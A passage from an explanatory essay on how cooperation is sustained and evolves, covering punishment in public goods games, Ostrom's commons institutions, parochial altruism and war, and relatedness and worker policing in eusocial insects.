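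Mental load also affects cooperation. In *The Impact of Cognitive Load on Cooperation and Antisocial Punishment*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) had players memorise numbers during the game. Those with longer numbers stopped cooperating sooner and punished cooperators more, but did not punish free riders more.

### Is punishment worth its price?

Most punishment experiments change one feature of the game at a time, so their results are hard to combine. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, varied 14 features at once, with 7,100 people in groups of 2 to 20. They ran each version of the game with and without punishment. To compare versions, they scored each group's earnings on a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everybody contributes everything.

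Punishment raised contributions from 73 to 80 percent of what players had, but lowered the average earnings score from 0.71 to 0.63. In a second wave of experiments, the score fell from 0.72 to 0.68, a drop that could be due to chance. Contributions were already high without punishment, so punishment had less room to raise them than in Fehr and Gächter's games, but the groups still had to pay for it.

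The effect of punishment varied widely around these averages. In the second wave, punishment cut the score from 0.72 to 0.40 in one version of the game and raised it from 0.63 to 0.81 in another. Whether players could talk mattered most by far. Longer games made punishment more worthwhile only if players could talk, while the price of punishing and the size of the penalty hardly mattered. Alsobay and colleagues also asked 53 academics and 500 members of the public to predict the results of new versions, and none did as well as a simple statistical model. Someone who is sure that punishment will help a particular group is therefore probably overconfident.

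Public disapproval is only a partial substitute for punishment. In *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* (2024), contributions rose throughout 40 rounds when players could fine one another, but rose for a while and then fell when players could only express disapproval publicly.

### Why size makes it harder

In a small group, people can see who is working and who isn't. In a hypothetical village, each farmer is supposed to spend a day clearing a shared canal. Each day's work produces benefits worth three days' work, shared equally among all the farmers. If everyone works, each farmer gives up one day and gains three, a net gain of two, whatever the size of the village. The table compares a village of 10 farmers with one of 1,000, assuming each farmer can watch nine others.

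| | 10 farmers | 1,000 farmers |
|---|---|---|
| What a farmer gets back from their own day's work | 0.3 days | 0.003 days |
| What a farmer saves by staying at home | 0.7 days | 0.997 days |
| Pairs of farmers who might deal with each other | 45 | 499,500 |
| Share of the other farmers who notice a particular shirker | All | 0.9 percent |

The temptation to shirk is only about two-fifths larger in the big village. The fall in the last row is far greater. By Nowak's rule, reputation can sustain cooperation here only if the chance of knowing what someone has done is above 1/3. The small village easily meets this condition, but the large one doesn't unless gossip reaches dozens of people for each one who saw the shirker. Villagers detected shirkers through personal knowledge of each other, which doesn't grow with the village.

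Experiments also suggest that the shrinking share matters less than one might expect. *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* (2024) doubled the return on each token from 0.4 to 0.8 in a game played once and found no significant change in giving. The return also had little influence on whether punishment paid off in Alsobay and colleagues' experiments. But neither study tested a return as small as 0.003. Some public goods, such as lighthouses, also avoid this problem because additional users don't reduce each person's benefit.

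The large village can hire guards. If each guard checks 20 farmers a day, five guards can check a tenth of the village, and paying them takes 0.005 days' work per farmer. Nine shirkers in ten would get away with it, so the fine would have to be about ten days' work to deter someone who cares only about their own gain. Fifty guards could check everybody, so a fine of one day would be enough. Paying them would take a twentieth of a day's work per farmer, far less than the two days each farmer gains when all of them work. The hard part is getting a thousand people to agree to pay the guards, and making sure the guards do their job.

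### Rules instead of personal knowledge

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had solved this problem, some of them for centuries. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she compared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems used by groups of about 50 to 15,000 people. Many economists had assumed that such resources would be ruined without state control or private ownership.

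The Swiss village of Törbel has shared its mountain pastures under written rules since the fifteenth century. Only citizens may use them, and an outsider who buys land there doesn't acquire the right. Under a rule of 1517, nobody may send more cows up the mountain in summer than they can feed through the winter. Cows and hay are easy to count, so neighbours don't need to judge each other's character. A local official fines those who break the rule and keeps half of the fine, which gives him a reason to punish and so deals with much of the second-order problem of who will do the punishing.

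In some irrigation systems in Spain, monitoring takes almost no extra effort. Farmers along a canal take water in a fixed order, so the next farmer is already waiting when a turn ends, and each will object if the other takes water out of turn. Fishermen at Alanya in Turkey draw lots for fishing spots and then rotate among them, and anyone who finds another boat on his spot has reason to complain.

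Ostrom found that the lasting systems shared several features. They had clear boundaries, so members knew who was entitled to what. The monitors were users themselves or answered to the users. A first offence brought a small fine, and repeated offences brought larger ones. The users could change the rules and had cheap ways to settle disputes. Large systems were built up from smaller ones.

If guards are few, only the threat of a heavy fine would deter the calculating shirker in the village of 1,000, but small fines can work on conditional cooperators. An offender who is fined learns that somebody is watching, and everybody else learns that they are not the only ones obeying the rules. Small fines also limit how far a quarrel can go. Fehr and Gächter describe how, without such limits, drivers in the American petrol queues of 1979 fought those who pushed in, and one motorist was shot dead.

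Ostrom chose many of her cases because they had lasted, so they show what lasting arrangements have in common but not how often people who try such rules succeed. She described failures too, such as Bodrum, also in Turkey, where the number of boats kept growing and rival groups of fishermen never agreed on limits. Her successes mostly involved stable populations who expected their children to depend on the same resource, so it is uncertain how much the same rules would help people who come and go.

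Societies with formal rules still need informal ones. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that informal sanctions work better where courts and police work well, because people there are less inclined to seek revenge. If so, societies with weak institutions also have worse informal enforcement, even though they need it most.

### Time, disease and insiders

Even a well-run cooperative system takes a great deal of effort. In the Philippines, members of irrigation associations called *zanjeras* give weeks of unpaid labour a year to maintain canals and rebuild dams that floods wash away. Reaching agreement also takes time. If ten farmers each speak for three minutes, a meeting lasts half an hour, but with a thousand farmers it would last 50 hours. Large groups therefore appoint representatives, and most members must accept decisions they did not help to make.

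Living close together also spreads parasites and disease. Larger cliff swallow colonies have more of the blood-sucking bugs that weaken and kill chicks. Measles leaves its survivors immune, so before vaccines it could persist only in populations of several hundred thousand, where enough children were born to keep it spreading. Dense groups can protect themselves with clean water and vaccination, but people can free-ride on these measures, since an unvaccinated person is safer if everyone else has been vaccinated.

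Anyone with the power to punish free riders can also use it for personal gain. Ribbonfarm argues that a ruler strong enough to make everybody cooperate would do better by robbing them. This is too pessimistic about rulers who expect to stay in power, since they also profit from a productive population. But the risk of abuse explains why Ostrom's communities kept their guards answerable to the people who used the shared resource.

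A group can also punish defectors without appointing anyone to do it. The Turkana, herders in East Africa, raid other peoples' cattle in parties of several hundred men, and a man who deserts puts the rest in danger. They have no central authority to punish him. According to *Moral Action as Cheater Suppression in Human Superorganisms* (Aunger, 2017), the community judges deserters informally and may beat, fine or exclude them, and people who were not on the raid join in. This means no chief can use his position to enrich himself, but a man's punishment depends on what his neighbours believe about him. Similarly, during the strike of 1984, British miners expelled strike-breakers from football teams and choirs, and made them sing on their own in chapel.

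## Whose good does cooperation serve?

Turkana men who beat a deserter after a cattle raid are protecting a public good that benefits only the Turkana. The herders they robbed would have been better off if more of the raiders had deserted. Laboratory games rarely include anyone in the herders' position, because the players' cooperation usually costs only the experimenter, who pays them. In ordinary life, a group's cooperation often harms outsiders, and some researchers think human generosity evolved partly because of that harm.

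### Generosity and war in one simulation

Darwin suspected that war between tribes had favoured people who stood by their own side. Choi and Bowles (2007) simulated how this could work in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*. They were as puzzled by hostility to outsiders as by generosity within the group, because a hostile person risks injury and misses chances to trade. They call the combination parochial altruism.

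The simulated foragers live in 20 groups, each with 26 members of the same generation, and a quarter of each generation moves to another group. Each person is either altruistic or selfish and either parochial or tolerant, and inherits the two traits separately. Only people who are both altruistic and parochial fight, because selfish people won't risk their lives for the group and tolerant people aren't hostile to outsiders.

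An altruist gives up 1 unit of payoff to produce 2 for the group, which all 26 members share, so the altruist gets back less than 0.08. When two groups meet peacefully, each tolerant person gains up to 2.6, depending on how many people in the other group are tolerant. People who are both tolerant and selfish therefore do best within any group. Choi and Bowles fixed the size of the groups, so a generous group can expand only by conquest.

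If $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the shares of tolerant people in two groups, the chance that their meeting turns hostile is

$$h = 1 - T_1 T_2.$$

The probability that a hostile meeting becomes a war equals the difference between the two groups' shares of fighters, because evenly matched groups tend to back off. If fighters make up 70 percent of one group and 50 percent of the other, the chance of war is 20 percent. In a war, 14 percent of the fighters on both sides die. If the stronger group wins, half of the losers' survivors also die, and the winners' children take their places. When the difference is 40 points or more, everyone on the losing side dies.

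The simulated population spends most of its time in or near one of two states. In the peaceful one, about 4 percent of people are parochial altruists and 24 percent of meetings are hostile. In the warlike one, two-thirds of people are parochial altruists and three-quarters of meetings are hostile. Chance occasionally moves the population from one state to the other, sometimes in fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years.

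Even in the warlike state, a parochial altruist would usually have more children by giving up either altruism or hostility to outsiders. The traits persist together because groups with many fighters mostly fight groups with few, and when they win, most of the families who take over the land carry both traits. The benefit of one fighter's risk therefore goes mainly to other fighters, which is the pattern Birch said a costly helping trait requires. Neither trait could spread this way alone, because a group conquers others only if it has members who are both hostile to outsiders and willing to fight for the group.

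The payoffs Choi and Bowles chose also show whose good this cooperation serves. The table gives what each person would gain if everyone in every group were the same type.

| Everyone is | Net gain from the public good | Gain from peaceful contact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerant and altruistic | 1 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| Tolerant and selfish | 0 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Parochial and altruistic | 1 | 0 | 1 |
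| Parochial and selfish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Everybody would be best off in the world in the first row, but the population does not settle there. People are worse off in the world of parochial altruists than in the world of peaceful egoists, even though parochial altruists are more generous.

Choi and Bowles acknowledge that nobody has found genes for either trait, and that upbringing can redirect or override hostility to outsiders. In the model in *A model for warfare in stratified small-scale societies* (2017), war arises without altruism, from individuals who each do what is best for themselves. According to *The demography of human warfare can drive sex differences in altruism* (2020), the evidence that generosity to insiders and hostility to outsiders occur together in real people is mixed.

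### How common was early war?

In the simulation's warlike state, 3.6 percent of the population dies in war each generation. Bowles had estimated a rate more than three times as high for real foragers, but anthropologists disagree bitterly about how much foragers fought. Some think war is older than our species, while others think it began when people settled down and started farming.

Bones cannot settle the matter for most of the period. *The controversial origins of war and peace* (Glowacki, 2024) points out that only a dozen or so African sites from the last 200,000 years of the Pleistocene have yielded especially informative human remains. Most finds are teeth and fragments, which don't show how anyone died. A lack of evidence for one kind of death therefore doesn't mean it didn't happen. These remains don't show that women died in childbirth, for example, though nobody doubts that they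 did.

One of the earliest sites with useful evidence of violence is the cemetery of Jebel Sahaba in Sudan, which is at least 13,400 years old. *New insights on interpersonal violence in the Late Pleistocene* (2021) reports clear projectile marks on 25 of the 41 skeletons with lesions. Some people had both healed and fresh wounds, so they had been injured more than once. The evidence from Nataruk in Kenya, about 10,000 years old, is weaker. Its excavators described a massacre of foragers, but *Bioarchaeology and evidence of violence* (2024) notes that other researchers attribute some of the injuries to damage after death.

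The other evidence comes from written accounts of recent foragers. Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg searched accounts of 21 mobile societies and found 148 killings, 34 percent of them between groups. They concluded that foragers were not particularly warlike. Glowacki objects that they counted zero war deaths for a society whenever the account mentioned war but gave no specific number. They counted zero for the Andaman Islanders, although the source describes parties rushing a camp at dawn and shooting as many men as they could.

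Glowacki also argues that the famously peaceful foragers are poor guides to the past, because many lived among stronger farming peoples. The Semai of Malaysia, for instance, seem to have avoided violence largely because they feared their neighbours. Most surveys find that foragers fought wars at least occasionally, and in one survey 90 percent of societies did so more often than "rarely or never".

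This makes the warlike state plausible but doesn't confirm it, because the surveys count societies that had war, while the simulation depends on how many people died in war in each generation.

### Love of insiders or hostility to outsiders?

A meta-analysis of 212 experiments found that people cooperate more with members of their own group than with outsiders, by about a third of a standard deviation. This means a randomly chosen decision toward an insider would be more generous than one toward an outsider about 59 percent of the time. The bias was larger in games where both players' choices affected the outcome than in those where one player simply gave to the other, perhaps because people expect insiders to return their help.

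*National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* (Romano, Sutter and colleagues, 2021) tested 18,411 people. Each had 10 units and could give any number to a partner, who received double that amount. People gave more to compatriots than to others in all 42 nations, and the difference was statistically significant in 39. When players were told that their choices would appear online, they gave more to everybody, but the bias toward compatriots stayed the same. So a wish to look good to compatriots does not seem to explain the bias.

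People who give foreigners less don't necessarily want to hurt them. The meta-analysis attributes the bias to extra help for insiders, and *Helping the ingroup versus harming the outgroup* found that groups based on shared moral beliefs favoured their own members more strongly without being more hostile to others. But Romano and colleagues admit that their game was not ideal for measuring a wish to harm others.

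When people do get the chance to do harm, they seem to harm their own group more than outsiders. Romano, Gross and De Dreu (2024), in *The nasty neighbor effect in humans*, had people in 51 countries play a contest between an attacker and a defender with 10 units each. Whatever the two spend on fighting is lost, but an attacker who spends more than the defender takes everything the defender has kept. For example, an attacker who spends 4 against a defender's 3 wins 7 and ends with 13. People spent more on both attack and defence against compatriots than against foreigners or strangers. In a British sample, players trusted compatriots with more money and also attacked them harder.

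Some animals show the same pattern, fighting their neighbours more fiercely than distant strangers. One likely reason is that neighbours compete for the same scarce things. The result is evidence against a general urge to harm foreigners, but it comes from contests between two individuals. In a war, harming outsiders also helps one's friends.

Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup (2025), in *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*, found that people who were more generous overall also favoured their own group more. This link fits parochial altruism better, though it reversed in some countries. They sorted 1,850 people into teams based on a colour-identification task and then let them give up a little money so that someone else gained more. The odds of doing so were about 4.6 times higher when the other person was a teammate. Before choosing, the players had competed against the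 other team for a bonus, which may have strengthened the bias.

### Partners in dishonesty

Cooperation can also harm outsiders even when the people cooperating don't dislike them. Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The collaborative roots of corruption*, asked pairs of people in Germany to roll dice in private, so nobody could check what they reported. Player A rolled and reported a number. Player B saw that report, then rolled and reported a number too. If the two numbers matched, each player earned that number in euros, and otherwise they earned nothing. Each pair played 20 rounds.

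Honest pairs would match about 17 percent of the time, but the 20 pairs reported a match 81.5 percent of the time, and half of the B players reported a match in every round. People who played both roles alone reported matches 55 percent of the time, so they also lied, but less. An honest pair would have cost the experimenters an average of €1.16 a round, but these pairs cost €8.56. A repeat in Britain gave similar results for pairs.

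Even when B earned €1 whatever the dice showed, the pairs reported matches 41.5 percent of the time, so some B players must have lied purely to enrich their partners. The money came from a research budget, which may have made lying easier. *Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) combined experiments with 10,923 people and found that groups lied less when their lies hurt a third party. People also lied more when their partners did, and lied more as a task went on. The paper's real-world example is Volkswagen, whose engineers worked together to cheat on emissions tests. By one estimate, the cheating caused 59 early deaths in the United States.

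Price-fixing is a common form of cooperation that benefits a group at others' expense. In the 1990s the American company Archer Daniels Midland and its Asian rivals fixed the price of lysine, an additive for animal feed. An FBI informant recorded an executive repeating a company saying, "our competitors are our friends and our customers are the enemy." The firms kept one another from cheating much as Ostrom's irrigators did. They knew who belonged, reported their sales to each other, and agreed that a firm that sold too much would buy from those that had sold too little.

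The conditions that make cooperation last therefore don't show whether it should last. Competition authorities in many countries try to break up cartels by granting immunity to the first member that confesses, which makes betrayal profitable. The firm that confesses harms the other members but helps their customers. Leib similarly recommends forgiving whistleblowers for their own part in a group's dishonesty.

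### Did war build large societies?

Peter Turchin, who studies history with mathematical models, thinks that war also explains cooperation among millions of people. Ten thousand years ago people lived in small communities, but today two states have more than a billion citizens each. Turchin calls such large societies ultrasocieties. He argues that war, as a violent form of cultural group selection, produced them by destroying or absorbing societies that could not cooperate on a large scale.

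In 2013 Turchin and three colleagues tested this against the history of Africa, Europe and Asia between 1500 BC and AD 1500. They divided the map into squares 100 kilometres wide and ran a simulation in which each farming square began as an independent society. Societies attacked their neighbours, winners annexed the losers' land, and the losers sometimes adopted the winners' institutions. Large states tended to break up unless they had institutions that held them together, and these were burdensome enough to die out in the absence of war. War was most intense where chariots and cavalry had spread from the Eurasian steppe.

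The simulation accounted for 65 percent of the variation in where and when large states appeared, but only 16 percent without the spread of military technology. In 2022 a larger team used Seshat, a databank of past societies, to compare 17 possible causes of growth in the size and complexity of societies. Farming productivity and military technology, especially iron weapons and cavalry, best predicted later growth.

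Horses could explain much of this without any increase in cooperation, because cavalry lets a ruler conquer and tax distant people whether or not they help each other. The 2013 data record the territory of large states, so they don't distinguish an empire that rules by terror from a willing federation. In 2021 a team that included Turchin retracted another study based on the databank, after critics showed that it had treated missing evidence of moralising gods as evidence that people did not believe in them. Critics of Fry and Söderberg made nearly the same complaint about war deaths.

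The test does support a connection between military competition and the size of states, but it doesn't show whether war was good for people. The writer Razib Khan calls war "a massive net positive for the species' posterity", but posterity includes only the descendants of those who survived.

### Trade, truces and bonobos

Groups also cooperate with each other, and did so long before states existed. Glowacki cites evidence that people traded stone for making tools at least 300,000 years ago, and that ostrich-eggshell beads linked people more than 3,000 kilometres apart for nearly 20,000 years, beginning about 50,000 years ago. Beads can also travel with migrants or brides, but people along the way still had to let them pass.

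The same people could both raid and make peace. The Andaman Islanders, whose dawn attacks Fry and Söderberg left out, also had a ceremony for ending feuds. The side that had committed the last offence hosted it. The visitors danced to vent their anger, then both sides sat down and wept together, exchanged weapons and gifts, and camped together for a few days.

Bonobos manage some of this without language. Members of different groups sometimes spend long periods together, grooming one another and sharing food, and nobody has reported a killing between groups. But at Kokolopori in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, 15 percent of encounters between groups led to injuries, and at another site, LuiKotale, 47 percent of the encounters in one three-month study involved large-scale fights between coalitions. Researchers don't know why bonobos are more tolerant than chimpanzees, but they suspect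 that strong alliances among females and weaker competition for food both contribute.

### What widens the circle

Groups keep the peace more easily when they gain more from contact than from fighting. A band in a drought benefits from friends whose land has had rain, whereas two bands that need the same waterhole have a reason to fight over it. But scarcity doesn't make war inevitable. Among the Pueblo farmers of the American Southwest, violence fell after about 1100 even as the population grew, probably because they formed larger political units and associations that drew members from several communities.

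Each group must also restrain its own aggressive members. In Choi and Bowles's formula, two groups that are both 90 percent tolerant still have a 19 percent chance of a hostile meeting, and the chance falls to 2 percent only when both are 99 percent tolerant. Peace is therefore a public good inside each group, and a young man who raids for glory is free riding on it. The norms and punishments that stop him are also useful for raising an army. In *The evolution of peace*, Glowacki argues that what makes peace possible also makes larger wars possible.

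People can treat outsiders better without caring less about their own group. Romano and colleagues found that nations differ little in how much people favour compatriots but considerably more in how much they give regardless of the recipient's nationality. People who saw plenty of chances to form new relationships gave more to both compatriots and foreigners. It is less clear whether better government reduces favouritism towards compatriots. Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup found less of it where governments were more effective, but Romano and colleagues found no such link.

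Expanding a cooperating group benefits everyone only if the group comes to include the people its cooperation harms. If more producers had joined the lysine cartel, farmers would have found it even harder to buy feed at a fair price.

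## How do insect colonies become superorganisms?

Most workers in an ant or honeybee colony have little to gain by failing to cooperate, whereas nearly all the cooperators described so far could benefit from it, at least briefly. Biologists can partly reconstruct how this difference evolved by comparing living wasps and bees. Some still nest alone, others have a few helpers, and others live in colonies whose workers can never become queens.

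### Staying at home

A solitary wasp has to leave her young to hunt, and they starve if she dies. *Insect Societies as Divided Organisms* (Strassmann and Queller, 2007) describes a helper as life insurance against this. Suppose each adult has an even chance of surviving until her brood is grown. Two females who nest apart raise one brood between them on average. If they share a nest and either can finish raising both broods, they fail only when both die, which happens one time in four, so they raise 1.5 broods on average. An experiment on a hover wasp confirmed that survivors save a dead nestmate's young.

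Termites and some aphids stay home because they live inside their food, in a log or a plant gall, and leaving is dangerous. Living there also means the young need little feeding. The first specialised helpers in these groups were generally soldiers.

The benefit of helping also depends on when the help is given. Di Pietro, Oliveira and Wenseleers (2025), in *Early-season helping yields increasing returns to scale at the onset of eusociality*, collected 20 nests of the paper wasp *Polistes gallicus*, each founded by one female. From each nest they removed none, about a quarter or about half of the workers that emerged early in the season. Twelve nests lasted long enough to produce males and new queens. Each additional worker added about the same amount to a nest's final output, but early workers also reared more workers. A colony member reared a new wasp about every 11 days, and a worker lives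 for about 19 days, so each early worker reared nearly two others. Output therefore rose at an increasing rate as a larger share of daughters stayed.

In a genetic model based on these numbers, a gene that made daughters stay could spread even if helpers reared young no more efficiently than lone mothers, as long as females mated only once. Paper wasps are already social, so the experiment could only imitate the first step towards colony life.

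### Why one father matters

In ants, bees and wasps, females develop from fertilised eggs and males from unfertilised ones, so males have no father. Two sisters with the same father share all the genes they got from him and on average half of those from their mother, which gives them a relatedness of 3/4, compared with 1/2 between a mother and daughter. Hamilton suggested that this might explain why worker castes evolved so often in these insects. But a female's relatedness to her brothers is only 1/4, so a helper who rears equal numbers of brothers and sisters has an average relatedness of 1/2 to them, the same as to her own offspring. Workers also evolved in termites, whose males do have fathers.

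Boomsma (2009), in *Lifetime monogamy and the evolution of eusociality*, made this equality the centre of his explanation. If parents mate with one partner for life, a sibling is worth as much to a helper's genes as an offspring, so any lasting advantage in rearing siblings is enough for helping to spread. If the queen mates equally with $k$ males, a helper's average relatedness to her siblings is

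$$0.25 + \frac{0.25}{k}.$$

If the mother mates with two males, a helper's average relatedness to her siblings is 0.375, and she must rear a third more siblings than she could have reared offspring to pass on as many genes. With ten males she must rear 82 percent more. The mother must also keep the same partner, because if she changes partners, her earlier young will be rearing half-siblings. Termite kings stay with their queens, and ant, bee and wasp queens mate only at the start of adult life and use the stored sperm from then on.

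Hughes et al. (2008) tested this idea by collecting mating records for 267 species of eusocial ants, bees and wasps and using their family tree to infer how their ancestors mated. Eusociality arose nine times in these insects, and in all eight lineages with data, the ancestral queens probably mated with a single male. Queens with more than two effective mates occurred only in groups whose workers had lost the ability to mate and replace the queen. This order follows from Boomsma's argument, because workers who can no longer mate have no reason to leave the colony, even when they are less closely related to its other members. Multiple mating can then benefit the colony, because genetically varied workers resist disease better.

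The ancestors of the social species might have mated once for reasons unrelated to helping. *The evolution of non-reproductive workers in insect colonies with haplodiploid genetics* points out that if most solitary species in the group also mated once, we would expect the ancestors of the social ones to have done so too. The same method would show that every eusocial lineage began with fatherless males, but solitary wasps have them too. The entomologist E. O. Wilson made a similar objection in Scientific American's *Monogamy and the Queen Bee*, saying that the study left out many lineages that never became eusocial. This is a fair criticism of the first result, but it doesn't explain why heavy multiple mating appears only where workers have lost their independence.

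Some models even favour multiple mating. Nonacs (2011), in *Monogamy and high relatedness do not preferentially favor the evolution of cooperation*, ran simulations in which a queen with several mates was more likely to have at least one daughter who helped, and helping often spread faster as a result. That advantage is large only if a few helpers make a big difference. In the paper wasps, the first few helpers made the least difference, and at the productivity Di Pietro and colleagues measured, helping could spread only with single mating. Davies and Gardner (2018), in *Monogamy promotes altruistic sterility in insect societies*, re-examined a model in which monogamy had no consistent effect on worker sterility. They allowed for genes that make only some workers sterile, and concluded that monogamy does promote sterility. Di Pietro and colleagues think helping could still have spread with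 multiple mating in a species that bred fast enough, so monogamy was probably a great help but not a strict requirement.

### The point of no return

A paper wasp who helps at a nest may later become a queen. In the Malaysian hover wasp *Liostenogaster flavolineata*, females inherit the nest in order of arrival, and the female next in line works less hard than the others. In most ants, by contrast, how a female is raised as a larva determines whether she becomes a queen or a worker, and a worker can never mate. Boomsma and Gawne regard this lifelong division as the point at which a colony becomes a superorganism. Apart from laying male eggs, a worker can pass on her genes only by helping the colony reproduce, much as a liver cell can pass on its genes only through the body's eggs or sperm.

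Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, accepts that fixed castes are a crucial threshold but doubts that insects crossed it without conflict. Under lifetime monogamy, an adult daughter loses nothing genetically by rearing siblings instead of offspring. But when a larva becomes a worker and her sister becomes a queen in her place, the worker gets nieces and nephews, with a relatedness of 0.25 to 0.375, instead of offspring at 0.5. A worker in a small colony also benefits from keeping the ability to mate, because the queen may die and there are few rivals to succeed her. The cells of early animals had no such conflicts because they were clones.

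Bourke suggests that growth helped colonies become superorganisms. One worker among ten has a fair chance of inheriting the nest, but one among ten thousand has almost none, so she loses little by giving up the ability to reproduce. Specialised workers then make the colony more productive, and it grows further. *Larger colony sizes favoured the evolution of more worker castes in ants* fits this account. The ancestors of ants with several kinds of worker had colonies of about 1,000, compared with about 280 for the ancestors of ants with one kind. The number of mates a queen had made no clear difference to how many kinds of worker evolved.

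Some animals are hard to place on either side of the threshold. Naked mole-rats and certain tropical wasps cannot live outside a colony. They dig or build, find food and defend themselves together, but their workers and breeders have no fixed physical differences. Boomsma considers these groups societies, not superorganisms. Bourke thinks that individuality is a matter of degree and that these groups come very close to being individuals.

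### Workers who police each other

Even workers who cannot mate can usually lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into sons. Selection on this behaviour depends on how closely a worker is related to the males produced in the colony. Her relatedness is 0.5 to her own son and 0.25 to the queen's son, who is her brother. Her relatedness to another worker's son depends on how many males the queen has mated with.

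Two workers with the same father have a relatedness of 0.75, and two with different fathers have 0.25. If the queen has mated equally with $k$ males, the chance that two workers have the same father is $1/k$, so their average relatedness is $0.25 + 0.5/k$. Each passes on half her genes to a son, which makes a worker's average relatedness to another worker's son $0.125 + 0.25/k$. She does better by rearing the queen's sons when

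$$0.25 > 0.125 + \frac{0.25}{k}, \quad \text{that is, when } k > 2.$$

| Males the queen has mated with | Relatedness to own son | Relatedness to queen's son | Relatedness to another worker's son | Apart from her own, whose sons does a worker gain most by rearing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 | Other workers' |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | No difference |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.208 | The queen's |
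| 10 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.15 | The queen's |

A worker's genes gain most from her own sons, however many males the queen has mated with. But if the queen has mated with more than two, each worker also gains by stopping the others from laying. Honeybee queens mate with many males, and honeybee workers eat one another's eggs, which biologists call worker policing. As a result, the queen produces nearly all the males. Policing also discourages workers from laying, because eggs that the others will eat are wasted effort. Strassmann and Queller note that few workers develop ovaries in species where the others remove most worker-laid eggs.

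Workers are free of this restraint when a colony loses its queen. In a comparison of wasps and bees, up to 40 percent of workers in queenless colonies began to lay eggs. Fewer workers laid in species whose workers were more closely related, and relatedness accounted for 62 percent of the variation.

Workers may police each other's egg-laying not only because of relatedness but also because workers that lay eggs may work less. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* argues that biologists had largely ignored this loss of work, and *Policing Relative Conflicts of Interest in Social Insects (2004)* summarizes the study as concluding that policing makes colonies more efficient. Relatedness determines how large the loss must be for policing to benefit a worker's genes. If the queen has mated once, a worker is 1.5 times as closely related to another worker's son as to a queen's son, so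 she gains by policing only if each worker-laid son reduces the number of queen's sons the colony raises by more than 1.5. If the queen has mated twice, any reduction is enough.

Workers can also eat eggs for reasons unrelated to policing. In the ant *Camponotus floridanus*, workers rarely lay while a healthy queen is present, yet they eat worker-laid eggs they find. *Innate and learned components of egg recognition in the ant Camponotus floridanus* suggests that they may destroy any egg that seems unfamiliar.

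### The conflicts that remain

Queens and workers have different evolutionary interests in how many males the colony raises. In a colony whose queen mated once, workers are three times as closely related to their sisters as to their brothers, so selection favours workers who invest three times as much in new queens as in males. The queen is equally related to her sons and daughters, so she does best with equal investment in both. In the ant *Formica exsecta*, queens lay the same proportion of male eggs however many mates they had, but workers kill many of the male larvae in colonies whose queen mated once.

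Larvae may also compete to become queens. Most social insects prevent this by giving extra food only to the few larvae that they rear as queens. Stingless bees of the genus *Melipona* give every larva the same food in a cell of the same size, and between 5 and 20 percent of females develop into queens, far more than the colony can use. The workers kill the surplus, so the colony wastes up to a fifth of its potential workforce. Leaf-cutter ants of the genus *Atta* avoid rivalry between queens by having only one in a nest of millions. When she dies, the fungus gardens rot and the colony dies too. A spare queen would prevent this, but the two queens might fight.

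In some species that start new colonies every year, workers kill the queen at the end of the season and raise their own sons. As expected from the table, this happens more often where queens mate once, because those workers also prefer each other's sons to the queen's. Bumblebee queens also typically mate once. In *Bombus terrestris* the queen produces most of the males, but *Workers dominate male production in the neotropical bumblebee Bombus wilmattae* reports that workers produce most of them in that species.

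Strassmann and Queller nevertheless think the most integrated colonies deserve to be called organisms. They define an organism as a unit whose parts cooperate closely for its survival and reproduction, with very little conflict among them. A flock of birds doesn't qualify, because its members compete for food and hide behind each other when a hawk comes. An organism can still contain some conflict. In an animal's body, for example, some stretches of DNA copy themselves throughout the genome even though this harms the body.

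Forsberg (2026), in *Bisamhället kan ses som en superorganism*, reports on a study from Lund University in Sweden that treats the honeybee colony as one animal that develops from a single bee, matures, ages and dies after a few years. When the colony reproduces, the old queen leaves with about half the bees and risks her life to find a new home, while a young queen inherits the nest and its stores. The study compares this to a mammal's care for her young. But the first young queen to emerge also searches the nest for her rival sisters and stings them to death in their cells. The colony therefore has some internal conflict, though it involves only a handful of its tens of thousands of bees.

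### The dispute of 2010

Most of this explanation rests on inclusive fitness, the method behind Hamilton's rule, which counts a gene's effects on relatives as well as on its carrier. In *The evolution of eusociality* (*Nature*, 2010), Nowak, the mathematician Corina Tarnita and Wilson argued that biologists did not need it. They said that inclusive fitness calculations work only under narrow assumptions, such as weak selection and effects that add up, whereas ordinary models of natural selection cover every case.

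They also disputed the biology, arguing that close relatedness is a consequence of eusociality and not its cause. In their account, a female builds a nest worth defending near a food supply, and a mutation stops her daughters from leaving. The group is a family only because the offspring who stay are her daughters. Selection then acts on the queen, and the workers are in effect robots she makes to extend her own abilities. In their model, eusociality was hard to start because even a few workers had to give the queen a large advantage, but it was stable once it began.

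Researchers published several replies in *Nature* the next year, one signed by 137 people. They argued that Hamilton's rule in its general form needs none of those narrow assumptions, and that it had led researchers to look for skewed sex ratios and worker policing. Boomsma, Beekman and colleagues (2011) argued from the insects' evolutionary history in *Only full-sibling families evolved eusociality*. In 2015 Xiaoyun Liao, Stephen Rong and David Queller reran the 2010 model with varying relatedness, which the original had kept constant, and found that eusociality was harder to evolve when relatedness was lower.

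Part of the dispute is only about how to count, since the two ways of counting often give the same result, as they did in Nowak's own model of group selection. The 2010 paper was right that assuming weak selection can be misleading. Di Pietro and colleagues used the kind of explicit genetic model that Nowak and his colleagues recommend, and found that a helping gene spreads more easily in small populations if it has a large effect. Their model still favoured monogamy, so relatedness can matter even when that method is used. The idea that workers are the queen's robots is harder to defend, because some workers lay their own eggs or kill her.

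### Supercolonies of near-strangers

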